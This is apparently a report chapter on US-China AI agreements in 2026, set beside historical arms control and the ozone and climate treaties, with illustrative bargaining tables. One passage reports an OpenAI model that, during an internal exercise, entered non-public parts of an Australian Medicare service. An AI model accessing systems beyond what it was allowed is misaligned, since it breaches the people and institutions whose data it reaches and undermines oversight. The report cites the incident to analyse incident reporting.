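The military understanding has a similar weakness. Bessent announced it on CNBC the day after the summit but described it in three inconsistent ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and that neither side should launch a major operation without a human.

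How much each side gives up depends on which decisions the rule covers. If it covered every decision, each navy would have to put a person in control of guns that can now shoot down incoming missiles automatically, and each army would have to do the same for drones that choose their own targets. If it covered only major operations, neither side would give up anything it is likely to want. The word "involved" is just as vague, because an officer who spends five seconds approving a computer's list of targets is involved. In late November, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

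Bessent insisted that it had "nothing to do with competition", which is probably why it was possible. In the same interview, he argued that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. On 10 November Bessent said in New York that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later the governments had still not announced a date, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported.

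The news reports cited here on the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen mention no separate session of AI officials and no exchange of testing methods, though either government could count the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. If a separate session did happen, it has had little visible effect on what either government says in public.

Missing a meeting date would be a small breach but an informative one, because holding a meeting is the easiest of these promises to keep and to check.

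### What is the incident channel worth?

The incident channel is the most useful item in the record because it addresses a hazard that neither side can handle alone. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. Australia is an American ally, but if the model had entered a Chinese government system instead, officials in Beijing might have taken it for an American attack.

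Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that an AI system from one country causes an incident in another. Without a warning, there is a 4% chance that the second country mistakes the incident for an attack and retaliates, in which case each country loses 100 points. A warning cuts that chance to 1%, which saves each country 3 points on average. But the country that sends it has to admit a failure and may reveal what its systems can do.

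| Cost of admitting the incident | Sender's net gain | Receiver's gain | Does the sender warn by choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 2 points | 1 | 3 | Yes |
| 5 points | −2 | 3 | No |
| 7 points | −4 | 3 | No |

If sending the warning sets the sender back 5 points, the two countries still gain 1 point combined, but the sender has a net loss of 2 points and keeps quiet. A duty to report solves this if incidents are evenly spread. With one incident from each country, each loses a net 2 points as sender and gains 3 as receiver, so both end up 1 point ahead. But if American systems cause two incidents for every Chinese one, the same duty leaves the United States 1 point worse off and China 4 points better off. The country with more AI agents at work abroad may therefore resist a strict duty.

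Reducing what each side loses by sending a warning would help more than making warnings compulsory. If a short notice without technical details cuts that loss from 5 points to 2, each side has its own reason to send it. Such notices suit a channel between governments that do not trust each other.

So far, the two governments have not said publicly who will staff the channel, what counts as an incident, or how the receiver should respond to an alert. The Americans had proposed a system for incidents that threaten national security, which would exclude most of the failures that companies could learn from. EconoTimes cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a country could still misread a technical event as an attack. The receiver might even suspect that a warning with no agreed meaning is a trick.

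Governments can also be slow to learn of incidents at AI companies. The Australian government learned of the June incident only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A hotline between Washington and Beijing is of little use if the company responsible has not noticed an incident or has not told its own government. The hotline therefore depends on domestic reporting rules, which each government can write without the other's consent.

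### The wider record

Other countries have mostly agreed on the same items. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security together with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signers committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

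The company signatures matter because two of the leading American developers promised alerts even though the American government did not join. France and Canada may therefore hear about some incidents that the American government has no duty to report. But the signers agreed to outside testing only "where appropriate", so each can decide when to accept it.

On 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Governments don't have to act on his appeal.

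The American position makes success within a year unlikely. In September Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported dialogue but warned that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States has also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that the technology had harmful elements.

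Xi argued the opposite. In July he called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai, and in Shenzhen he urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. But in these accounts he did not name any limit that China would accept on its own developers. China gives up little by calling for coordination as long as nobody takes up the call, and the call appeals to the developing countries that China is courting with its new AI organisation.

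The two positions leave room for a deal between Washington and Beijing alone. A bilateral limit with no international body behind it would avoid much of Trump's objection to global rules, but it would give every other country no say in a hazard that affects them too.

### Integrative issues first, or only cheap ones?

| Item | Cost to the parties | Possible joint gain | Can the others check it? |
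|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Almost none | Large, but both would probably comply anyway | No |
| Regular dialogue | Officials' time | Small by itself | Yes |
| Incident channel | Low to set up, higher to use | Large in a crisis | They can see alerts, but not silence |
| Exchange of testing methods | Low to moderate | Moderate | Partly |
| Humans in major military operations | Low as worded | Moderate | No |
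| "Minimum guardrails" | Unknown | Unknown | Not without a definition |
| Paris Call | Low | Modest without the United States and China | Partly |

All the items with a clear meaning are integrative, meaning every party could end up better off. But governments have started with the issues that require them to give up the least. If they were settling issues in order of joint gain, they would have started with something like the deal to slow down in the earlier race example, which adds 45 points. Over the same months they left the disputes over chips and rare earths unresolved, and the United States made the chip dispute worse.

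The record mostly fits the six conditions. The two sides share a hazard, gain about equally from avoiding it, and can agree without asking a legislature. The exception is the fourth condition, that each party can see whether the others comply, which neither the nuclear statement nor the military understanding meets at all. This doesn't show that the condition is too strict, because nobody knows whether the parties are keeping these promises or whether the promises changed anything. But it suggests that checking matters only as far as a party could gain by cheating. Two states that have promised to delay a powerful model need inspectors because either could gain by breaking the promise, while two states that both want human control of their missiles can do without them.

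More hopefully, the easy agreements may prepare the way for harder ones. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw the September summit's emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". Officials who have exchanged a few honest warnings might trust each other to keep to a limit on training runs, a process Walton and McKersie would call attitudinal structuring. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly suggested starting with nonsensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder even that.

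The less hopeful reading, in line with Fearon's warning, is that the statements are vague because neither government thinks anyone could enforce firmer promises. Two years of statements fit both readings. Since 2024, the promises have broadened from nuclear weapons to military operations in general, but keeping them would require the governments to give up little more than before.

Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Agreeing on a definition of an incident would be a modest step, but it would require a greater sacrifice than anything governments have agreed to so far, because each government would have to report events it would rather hide.

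## What does arms control show about joint gains between rivals?

Rivals have promised to give up much more in arms control than the United States and China have over AI. They have scrapped half-built battleships, left their cities open to missile attack, and let enemy inspectors live beside their missile factories. In each of five well-known attempts at arms control between 1921 and 1987, both sides stood to save money or lower the risk of war, but they also argued over who would come out stronger.

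### The Baruch Plan: who gives up what first?

In June 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, its representative Bernard Baruch offered to give them up. Under his plan, a new international authority would own or manage every activity that could lead to a bomb, and would license and inspect all other atomic activities. The United States and the Soviet Union would have avoided an arms race, and every country could have shared in the civilian benefits of atomic energy.

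The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the order of the steps. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of Baruch's speech to a United Nations commission, the United States would stop making bombs only after controls were working, but one of the new international authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have learned about the Soviet Union's uranium and then halted the process, having given up very little. The American commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained at the time that the Soviet Union had only two things to bargain with, its uranium and the state of its research. The United States wanted to learn about both before deciding whether to continue.

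Suppose the Soviet Union would gain 30 points if the Americans carried out the whole plan, but lose 20 if they stopped after the survey. It should agree only if it thinks the Americans are more than 40% likely to finish. If it had to risk only 5 points before finding out whether the Americans would reciprocate, a chance of about 14% would be enough.

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. Governments would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and each country would punish violators under its own laws. Like Baruch's plan, Gromyko's left the other side with most of the risk.

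Ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then kept the plan from going further. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko was still "certain" forty years later that Stalin would not have given it up. American officials thought they could accept failure because one of their war plans assumed that the American nuclear monopoly would probably last until 1956, but it ended in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959.

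A better sequence might not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think several obstacles would each have been enough to make it fail, including Stalin's refusal to admit inspectors and the American belief that the bomb brought diplomatic power. The case therefore shows that a huge joint gain is not enough for a deal, but it doesn't show which obstacle mattered most.

The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, an earlier American draft, had a more promising answer to the fear of betrayal. It proposed spreading the authority's plants across several countries, so that no country would be left with all of them if the system collapsed.

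### The Washington Naval Treaty: a fixed ratio

After the First World War, the United States and Japan kept building battleships, and Britain had to try to match them. The race was expensive for all three. Japan's delegates came to the Washington conference of 1921–22 hoping to escape "the burden of defense that stifles our industry" (quoted in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*). Even after the resulting treaty, the navy took about 15% of Japan's national spending, compared with 7% in Britain, according to figures Britain's naval minister gave Parliament (Hansard, 1925).

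The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened by proposing that the three navies build no large warships for ten years, scrap those under construction, and then keep to a ratio of 10:10:6 for the United States, Britain and Japan. Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922* (1922) describes this as a proposal to destroy over half of the three countries' combined tonnage, built or being built.

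The countries all gained from the savings, but they fought over their shares when they negotiated the ratio between their fleets. Japan's admirals calculated that they needed a fleet 70% the size of the American one to win a war in the western Pacific. 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) explains that the Americans insisted on 60% because the US Navy had made much the same calculation. The official text from Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1924), sets the limits at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. At 70%, Japan would have had 367,500 tons, a difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

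American codebreakers had read Japan's diplomatic messages, so the negotiators knew that Tokyo would accept 60% if it had to. The Americans and British "only had to wait them out", American Heritage wrote. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) also says the intercepts helped push Japan to its minimum. But Hughes had fixed his plan before the conference and hardly changed it, so he might have held firm without the intercepts.

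In return, Japan got an agreement that the three countries would not further fortify most of their Pacific islands, which made it harder for an American fleet to fight near Japan. This was a logroll, since the United States cared more about the naval ratio and Japan more about its home waters. Britain accepted equality with the United States because it expected to come third if the race continued.

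The treaty was easy to check because battleships are hard to hide. Its main weakness was its limited scope. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) describes how the navies turned unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers and competed in cruisers, destroyers and submarines. A conference in 1927 failed to limit these smaller ships, and the powers did not agree on cruisers until 1930. By then, Japanese officers were openly challenging the ratio. Japan invaded Manchuria in 1931, gave notice in 1934 that it would not renew the limits, and was free of them by the end of 1936.

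The three powers saved money for about 14 years, but the division that made the deal possible also gave Japanese nationalists a lasting grievance.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: restraint now, disarmament later

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent this, and especially to keep West Germany from getting its own bomb. They drafted the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968.

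Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. In return, they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear states to negotiate disarmament "in good faith". The treaty recognised as nuclear states the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967.

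The joint gain from the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended beyond the superpowers. Many governments wanted a bomb only if their neighbours got one, so they valued a promise that covered those neighbours. The dispute over how to divide the gain was about status and timing. States without the bomb gave up the option of building one as soon as they joined, but the nuclear states could put off disarmament. World stockpiles kept growing until the mid-1980s, when they reached about 70,000 warheads.

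India refused to join because it considered the treaty discriminatory. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Pakistan and Israel also stayed out, and North Korea joined but later left and built a bomb. Inspectors did not discover Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, because they had mostly visited sites that Iraq had declared.

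By 2025 nine countries had nuclear weapons, far fewer than Kennedy feared. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since West Germany and Japan also had American promises of protection, and nuclear weapons are expensive. But almost every country has joined the treaty, which suggests that a very unequal bargain can last if most of the weaker parties gain from one another's restraint.

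This is the model for Belfield's proposal to trade AI chips for safety regulation. The history suggests that countries without frontier developers should ask for their benefits on a schedule, because they will have little leverage once they give up the alternative.

### SALT I: trading defence for offence

By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union each had enough missiles to destroy the other, and both were starting to build defences against them. If one side could shoot down half of the incoming missiles, the other would need twice as many to do the same damage, and both would have spent more without becoming safer.

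The Soviet Union wanted to limit missile defences first because it feared American technology, while the United States wanted to limit offensive missiles because the Soviet Union was quickly building more of them. In May 1971 the two governments agreed to negotiate on both together, and a year later Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I).

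The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each side to two defended sites with 100 interceptors each, later cut to one site. An accompanying five-year agreement froze long-range missile launchers at roughly 1,700 for the United States and 2,350 for the Soviet Union. The United States had fewer launchers but more bombers and about twice as many warheads. Comparing only one type of weapon would have made the deal look lopsided to whichever side had fewer of that type.

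Both sides checked compliance by satellite, which was possible because missile silos and large radars are visible from space. They also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide what the satellites were counting. The Soviet Union built a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk in the 1980s, but American satellites found it long before it could have made much difference. Moscow eventually admitted the breach and dismantled the radar.

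As in 1922, the competition moved to what the negotiators had not limited. The freeze covered launchers, so both sides put several warheads on each missile, and the number of warheads rose sharply. Henry Kissinger, who had run much of the negotiation for Nixon, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of such missiles.

The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States left it in 2002 to build defences against smaller states. SALT II, the follow-up treaty on offensive weapons, was never ratified. Jimmy Carter and Brezhnev signed it in June 1979, and it gave each side the same limit of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250. Many senators already disliked the treaty when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and Carter then asked the Senate to put off the vote. Both governments mostly kept to the limits anyway until 1986, when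 Ronald Reagan dropped them. Both leaders had preferred the deal to none, but Carter could not get it through the Senate.

### The INF Treaty: unequal cuts

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile that could hit any city in Western Europe. In 1981 Reagan proposed that neither side have any land-based missiles of this range. Since the United States had not yet deployed its own in Europe, the Soviet Union would have given up existing missiles in return for planned ones, and it refused.

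The Soviet delegation walked out of arms talks in late 1983, when American missiles began to arrive in Europe. But the deployment had made the lack of a deal worse for the Soviet Union, because the new Pershing II could reach Soviet territory from West Germany in minutes. Mikhail Gorbachev later compared it to a pistol held to his country's head. In December 1987, he and Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

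The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, yet this reduced the threat to Soviet territory more than the threat to American territory. The American missiles in Europe could strike the Soviet Union itself, while the banned Soviet missiles were aimed mainly at Europe and Asia. Both countries also removed weapons that left leaders very little time to decide whether an attack was real.

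Each side stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants and sent others to bases at short notice. A complete ban made the inspectors' work simpler, because a single banned missile would prove a violation. These inspections put few other secrets at risk, as Coe and Vaynman would expect.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty lasted 31 years. From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a missile the treaty banned, which Russia denied. American officials also objected that China was free to build such weapons. The United States withdrew in August 2019.

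### How the six conditions did

| Case | Shared hazard or different priorities | Better than no deal | Acceptable relative gains | Easy to check | Timely answer to a breach | Support at home | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | Not for Stalin | No | No | Doubtful | Weak | Never adopted |
| Washington Naval Treaty | Yes | Yes | Barely, for Japan | Yes | Yes | Lost in Japan | About 14 years |
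| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | For most | For most | Partly | Partly | In most countries | In force, with holdouts |
| ABM Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until 2001 | 30 years |
| INF Treaty | Yes | After 1983 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 31 years |

The pattern supports the conditions, but anyone who fills in such a table already knows how each case ended, which may influence the entries. Comparing 1946 with 1972 is more informative because the same rivals faced a shared hazard both times. By 1972 they also had roughly equal forces, so neither had to disarm first, and they had satellites that could check a deal without inspectors. But Stalin had died and both sides had been through the Cuban missile crisis, so equal forces and satellites cannot explain the whole difference.

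The condition on checking is too strict as it stands. In the autumn of 1991 George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev answered with similar cuts a week later. The two countries removed thousands of warheads from service without a treaty or inspections. Each wanted to get rid of these weapons anyway, partly because the Soviet Union was falling apart and might lose control of its arsenal. Neither side had much to gain by cheating, which is also true of the AI promises made so far.

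### After New START

New START, the last treaty to limit the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, expired in February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed each up to 18 inspections a year. The inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine.

Trump wants a new agreement that includes China. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads and the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. An equal limit would require the United States and Russia to cut almost 90% of their warheads or let China build thousands more. A limit in proportion to current stockpiles would hold China to about 12% of the American total, a much lower ratio than the 60% that Japan's navy resented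 under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922.

The three leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the same day that Trump and Xi discussed AI. They announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation, and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement included no steps towards limits.

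That morning, Trump had told Fox News that China would stop building if the United States cut 2,000 warheads, which he called "a hard thing" to do. If his account is right, the two sides have begun to discuss terms. The cut would still leave the United States with about five times as many warheads as China. Xi's statement omitted China's usual demand that the two larger powers make deep cuts before it joins any talks, though it is too early to tell whether he has dropped that demand.

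China has broken off nuclear talks with the United States before, declining to continue after a meeting in November 2023 and citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The nuclear dialogue is as vulnerable to unrelated disputes as the AI dialogue, and it also postpones the question of how much each side may have.

### The treaties that nobody signed

Arms control looks more successful than it is because historians can study treaties much more easily than deals that governments never tried to make. Suppose rivals have 100 chances to limit weapons, of which 20 would require little sacrifice and 80 would require a real one. They sign 16 of the easier deals and keep them all, but sign only 4 of the harder ones and keep 2. States would then have kept 90% of the 20 treaties they signed, even though only 2 of the 80 harder chances led to a lasting deal.

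Fearon's warning about enforcement applies here too. Most of the well-known arms control treaties that lasted limited things that satellites or spies could count. They provide little evidence about what happens when governments try to limit something hidden, as the bioweapons protocol did before it collapsed.

Failed arms control efforts are as useful as the successes for judging whether joint gains lead to agreement. The Baruch Plan failed over the order of the steps, the 1927 naval conference over the distribution of smaller ships, and SALT II because of domestic politics. Both sides could have gained from a deal in all three cases, so a large joint gain is weak evidence that rivals will agree on AI.

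The treaty record also has the opposite bias, understating how often rivals hold back when it suits them both, because it leaves out informal restraint such as the withdrawals of 1991.

### Which lessons carry over to AI?

The most important difference between naval limits and limits on frontier AI is that battleships earned no revenue. A government that stopped building one saved its whole cost, so naval limits would have benefited governments even if nobody had feared a war. A limit on frontier AI would save some spending on data centres, but it would also delay products that bring in enormous revenue. The joint gain therefore has to come mainly from the reduction in risk, and a government that doubts the risk has little reason to sign. AI's commercial value does help in one way, because states can offer each other cheap access to AI in return for cooperation, which they could not do with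 battleships.

Private ownership of AI companies makes it harder to secure support at home for a treaty. Private shipyards built many of the warships of the 1920s, but navies were their customers, so governments could stop the work by cancelling orders. AI companies have customers all over the world and can lobby against a treaty that would cost them sales. But governments already license private banks, airlines and nuclear plants, so they know how to apply an international rule to companies.

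Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a state can be sure of retaliating after a surprise attack. That helped the superpowers accept unequal numbers in 1972 and 1987, because a few hundred missiles more or less would not have decided a war (in the terms used here, *k* was low). Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops bringing an advantage, so a small inequality in an AI deal may worry the weaker side much more. The danger is also harder to see, because the worst AI accidents are still hypothetical, whereas negotiators in 1946 had photographs of Hiroshima.

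The balance of power is more favourable to an AI agreement than it was to the Baruch Plan in 1946. The Soviet Union was then three years from its first bomb, while China's best AI models are less than a year behind the American ones, so neither side would have to give up a monopoly.

The order of the steps matters for AI as much as it did then. If China had to declare all its chips while American developers only promised to slow down once the checks were working, it could raise the same objection Wallace did. The two governments could instead exchange disclosures of similar value, a few at a time.

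Negotiators should also expect developers to put their effort into whatever a treaty does not limit. When treaties limited battleships, navies turned to carriers and cruisers, and when treaties limited missiles, the superpowers put more warheads on each one. AI developers would probably respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, as Kaplan predicts. A treaty would need either several limits at once or a quick way to add new ones.

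Arms control is much harder when the technology changes as quickly as AI does. The naval powers took eight years to extend their limits to cruisers. Some researchers want governments to revise limits on the computing power used in training as often as every couple of months, according to Scholefield and colleagues. The INF Treaty took six years from proposal to signature, and SALT I took two and a half. Either would be far too slow for a technology in which the leader is six to nine months ahead. The Washington conference took only 12 weeks, partly because Hughes arrived with a list of specific ships to scrap. To propose similarly specific cuts for AI, a government would first need a unit of measurement that both sides accept, and nobody has yet found one as simple as warship tonnage.

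## What do the ozone and climate negotiations show?

Companies made money selling refrigerants and fossil fuels, so limiting them meant giving up revenue. In this respect, the ozone and climate talks resemble a bargain over AI more closely than the treaties that scrapped battleships do. With both ozone and climate, a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost, while the whole world benefits. Each country therefore has a reason to free-ride, or enjoy protection that others pay for. Governments largely overcame this problem for the ozone layer, but not for the climate.

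### The ozone bargain of 1987

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that these chemicals would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer. The United States then used nearly half of the world's CFCs. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein 2008) describes how American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, while the European Community preferred to "wait and learn". Britain worried about Imperial Chemical Industries, one of its largest companies.

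The Reagan administration was divided until its economic advisers concluded that controls would cost much less, and bring much more, than expected. The Environmental Protection Agency reached a similar conclusion. Sunstein takes its figures from the economist Scott Barrett and sets them beside a prominent estimate for the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997:

| What the United States would do | Benefit to it | Cost to it | Net gain |
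|---|---|---|---|
| Join the Montreal Protocol with other countries | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | $3,554 billion |
| Make the same CFC cuts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | $1,352 billion |
| Join the Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion | −$313 billion |

(The ozone figures are in 1985 dollars and the climate figures in 1990 dollars.)

The ozone benefits are so large because the agency expected more than five million deaths from skin cancer by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 if CFC use fell by half. Sunstein acknowledges that the agency may have wanted the agreement to look good. But even if the agency had overstated the benefits a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded the costs of joining.

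On these numbers, the United States had no reason to free-ride, because it would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent on cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them. With a treaty, the gain rose to about $170. The Montreal Protocol, concluded in September 1987, required a 50% cut in CFCs by 1998, a compromise between the 95% cut the Americans wanted and the freeze the Europeans offered. Later amendments turned the cut into a complete phase-out.

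### How free-riders came to gain by joining

Other countries were harder to bring in. Poorer ones used few CFCs, but their demand was growing, and factories could move there from countries that had joined. Economists call this shift "leakage".

The Montreal Protocol made leakage less attractive in two ways. It limited each member's consumption (production plus imports minus exports) as well as its production, so a member could not close its own factories and import the same chemicals instead. It also banned trade with non-members in CFCs and in products that contained them. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes how the market open to non-members shrank as more countries joined, until the treaty reached a tipping point where staying out made little sense.

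Suppose a country loses 4 points by giving up CFCs and gains 1 point of protection from its own cuts. It gets the protection from other countries' cuts either way, so it does 3 points better outside the treaty. Now suppose it would lose 10 points if it were shut out of the whole world market, and proportionately less if it were shut out of only part of it. A fund might also compensate countries that join for the 4 points they lose.

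| Share of the world market inside the treaty | Gain from joining with a trade ban alone | Gain from joining with a ban and a fund |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −3 | 1 |
| 20% | −1 | 3 |
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 90% | 6 | 10 |

With the ban alone, the country joins once the agreement covers more than 30% of the market. Barrett explains in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that trade sanctions can turn participation into a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what most others are doing.

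A trade ban usually also hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders may doubt the threat. In this case they had reason to believe it, because members feared that production would move to countries outside the treaty, which would cost members sales and damage the ozone layer anyway. According to Barrett, members never had to impose the ban. When Russia threatened to break its commitments, an implicit threat to restrict its trade was enough.

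The ban on its own could have forced poor countries into a treaty that left them worse off than no treaty. In 1990 governments therefore set up a fund, paid for by rich countries, to cover the "agreed incremental costs" of switching to other chemicals. It started with $240 million and had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. In this report's terms, the ban lowered a country's walk-away value and the fund was a side payment. China and India stayed out in 1987 but joined in 1991 and 1992. Because the ban and the fund arrived at about the same time, it is hard to tell which mattered more.

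All this depended on having substitutes for CFCs. American producers had made progress on substitutes by 1986, and the companies that made CFCs were best placed to make them, so the treaty gave these companies a new market as it closed the old one. A panel of technical experts, many of them from the industries concerned, advised governments on which uses had a workable alternative. Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), also by Barrett, points out that this encouraged further inventions, since a company that developed a new substitute could expect governments to phase out the old chemical.

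### Kyoto and the Senate

The Kyoto Protocol set fixed targets for industrial countries. By 2008–12, the European Union had to cut its greenhouse gas emissions to 8% below 1990 levels, the United States to 7% below and Japan to 6% below. Developing countries had no limits.

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution against any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set no limits for developing countries in the same period. Sunstein notes that the Montreal Protocol would have failed the second test, because it gave developing countries an extra ten years. Yet the Senate had approved that treaty unanimously, which suggests that senators cared less about equal timing than about what the cuts would cost. Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate, and George W. Bush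 rejected it in 2001.

The Kyoto Protocol would have brought Americans little benefit because it would have reduced warming by only about 0.03°C by 2100, according to the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The countries together may still have had something to gain. Barrett (1998), in *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol*, found that the total benefits should exceed the costs if countries made the cuts wherever they were cheapest. By Sunstein's figures, the treaty with worldwide trading in emission permits would have produced a net gain of $37 billion, from $96 billion in benefits and $59 billion in costs. But the United States would have lost $79 billion, paying $91 billion for $12 billion in benefits, while the rest of the world gained $116 billion.

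A side payment of more than $79 billion could in theory have persuaded the United States and still left other countries better off as a group. But nobody was going to pay the richest country, which was also the largest polluter at the time, to stop polluting.

Countries that joined faced little consequence for missing their targets. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 25% above it, and Canada later withdrew from the treaty. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) explains that this penalty did not work because the country could refuse to join the next period unless the others loosened its limit by 130 tonnes.

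Trade law works better because the injured party punishes the violator. In 2003 the European Union threatened tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, such as Florida citrus, in response to illegal American tariffs on steel. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect.

### Historical responsibility and who pays

Once governments fix a limit on the world's total emissions, every tonne that one country may emit is a tonne that another may not. Barrett calls this division a zero-sum game. The parties also disagree about how to measure what each of them owes:

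| Share of the world's greenhouse gas emissions | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| In 2000 | 20.6% | 14.0% | 14.7% |
| From 1850 to 2002 | 26.5% | 29.3% | 7.8% |

If countries divided a $100 billion bill by their emissions in 2000, China would owe $14.7 billion. Dividing it by emissions since 1850 would lower China's share to $7.8 billion and more than double the European Union's. Developing countries argue that rich ones caused most of climate change, and rich countries reply that nobody can solve it without China and India. Better data will not settle the argument, because both claims are true.

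Even the choice of baseline year affects how much each side has to cut. In 2009 American legislators proposed cutting emissions by 20% from the 2005 level. Measured from 1990, the baseline the Europeans preferred, that was a cut of only about 7%. The earlier year suited the European Union because its new eastern members had closed many of their most polluting factories after communism collapsed.

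The harm from climate change was also less evenly shared than the harm from ozone loss. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that 2.5°C of warming would cost India about 4.9% of its national income and Africa 3.9%, but the United States only 0.45% and China 0.22%, while Russia would gain. These old estimates are very rough, and Sunstein warns that the true damage could be higher. But they help explain why the largest emitters were not the most eager to act.

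### From Copenhagen to Antalya

Governments hoped to agree on a successor to Kyoto at Copenhagen in December 2009. Instead, the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa drafted a short accord of voluntary pledges in the final hours. Several other governments objected, and the conference "took note" of the accord rather than adopting it. Rich countries also promised to raise $100 billion a year for poorer ones by 2020, a goal they reached two years late.

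The Paris Agreement of 2015 avoided the dispute over shares by letting each country choose its own pledge. Almost every country joined, but a country that misses its target faces no penalty. *UN projections say world is losing ground* (Borenstein 2026) reports that in October 2026 the United Nations projected 2.6°C of warming by 2100 if every country keeps its promises and 2.8°C on the current path. The Paris goal is to stay well below 2°C. In 2015 the projections were 3°C or more, though cheaper solar panels and batteries account for part of the improvement since then.

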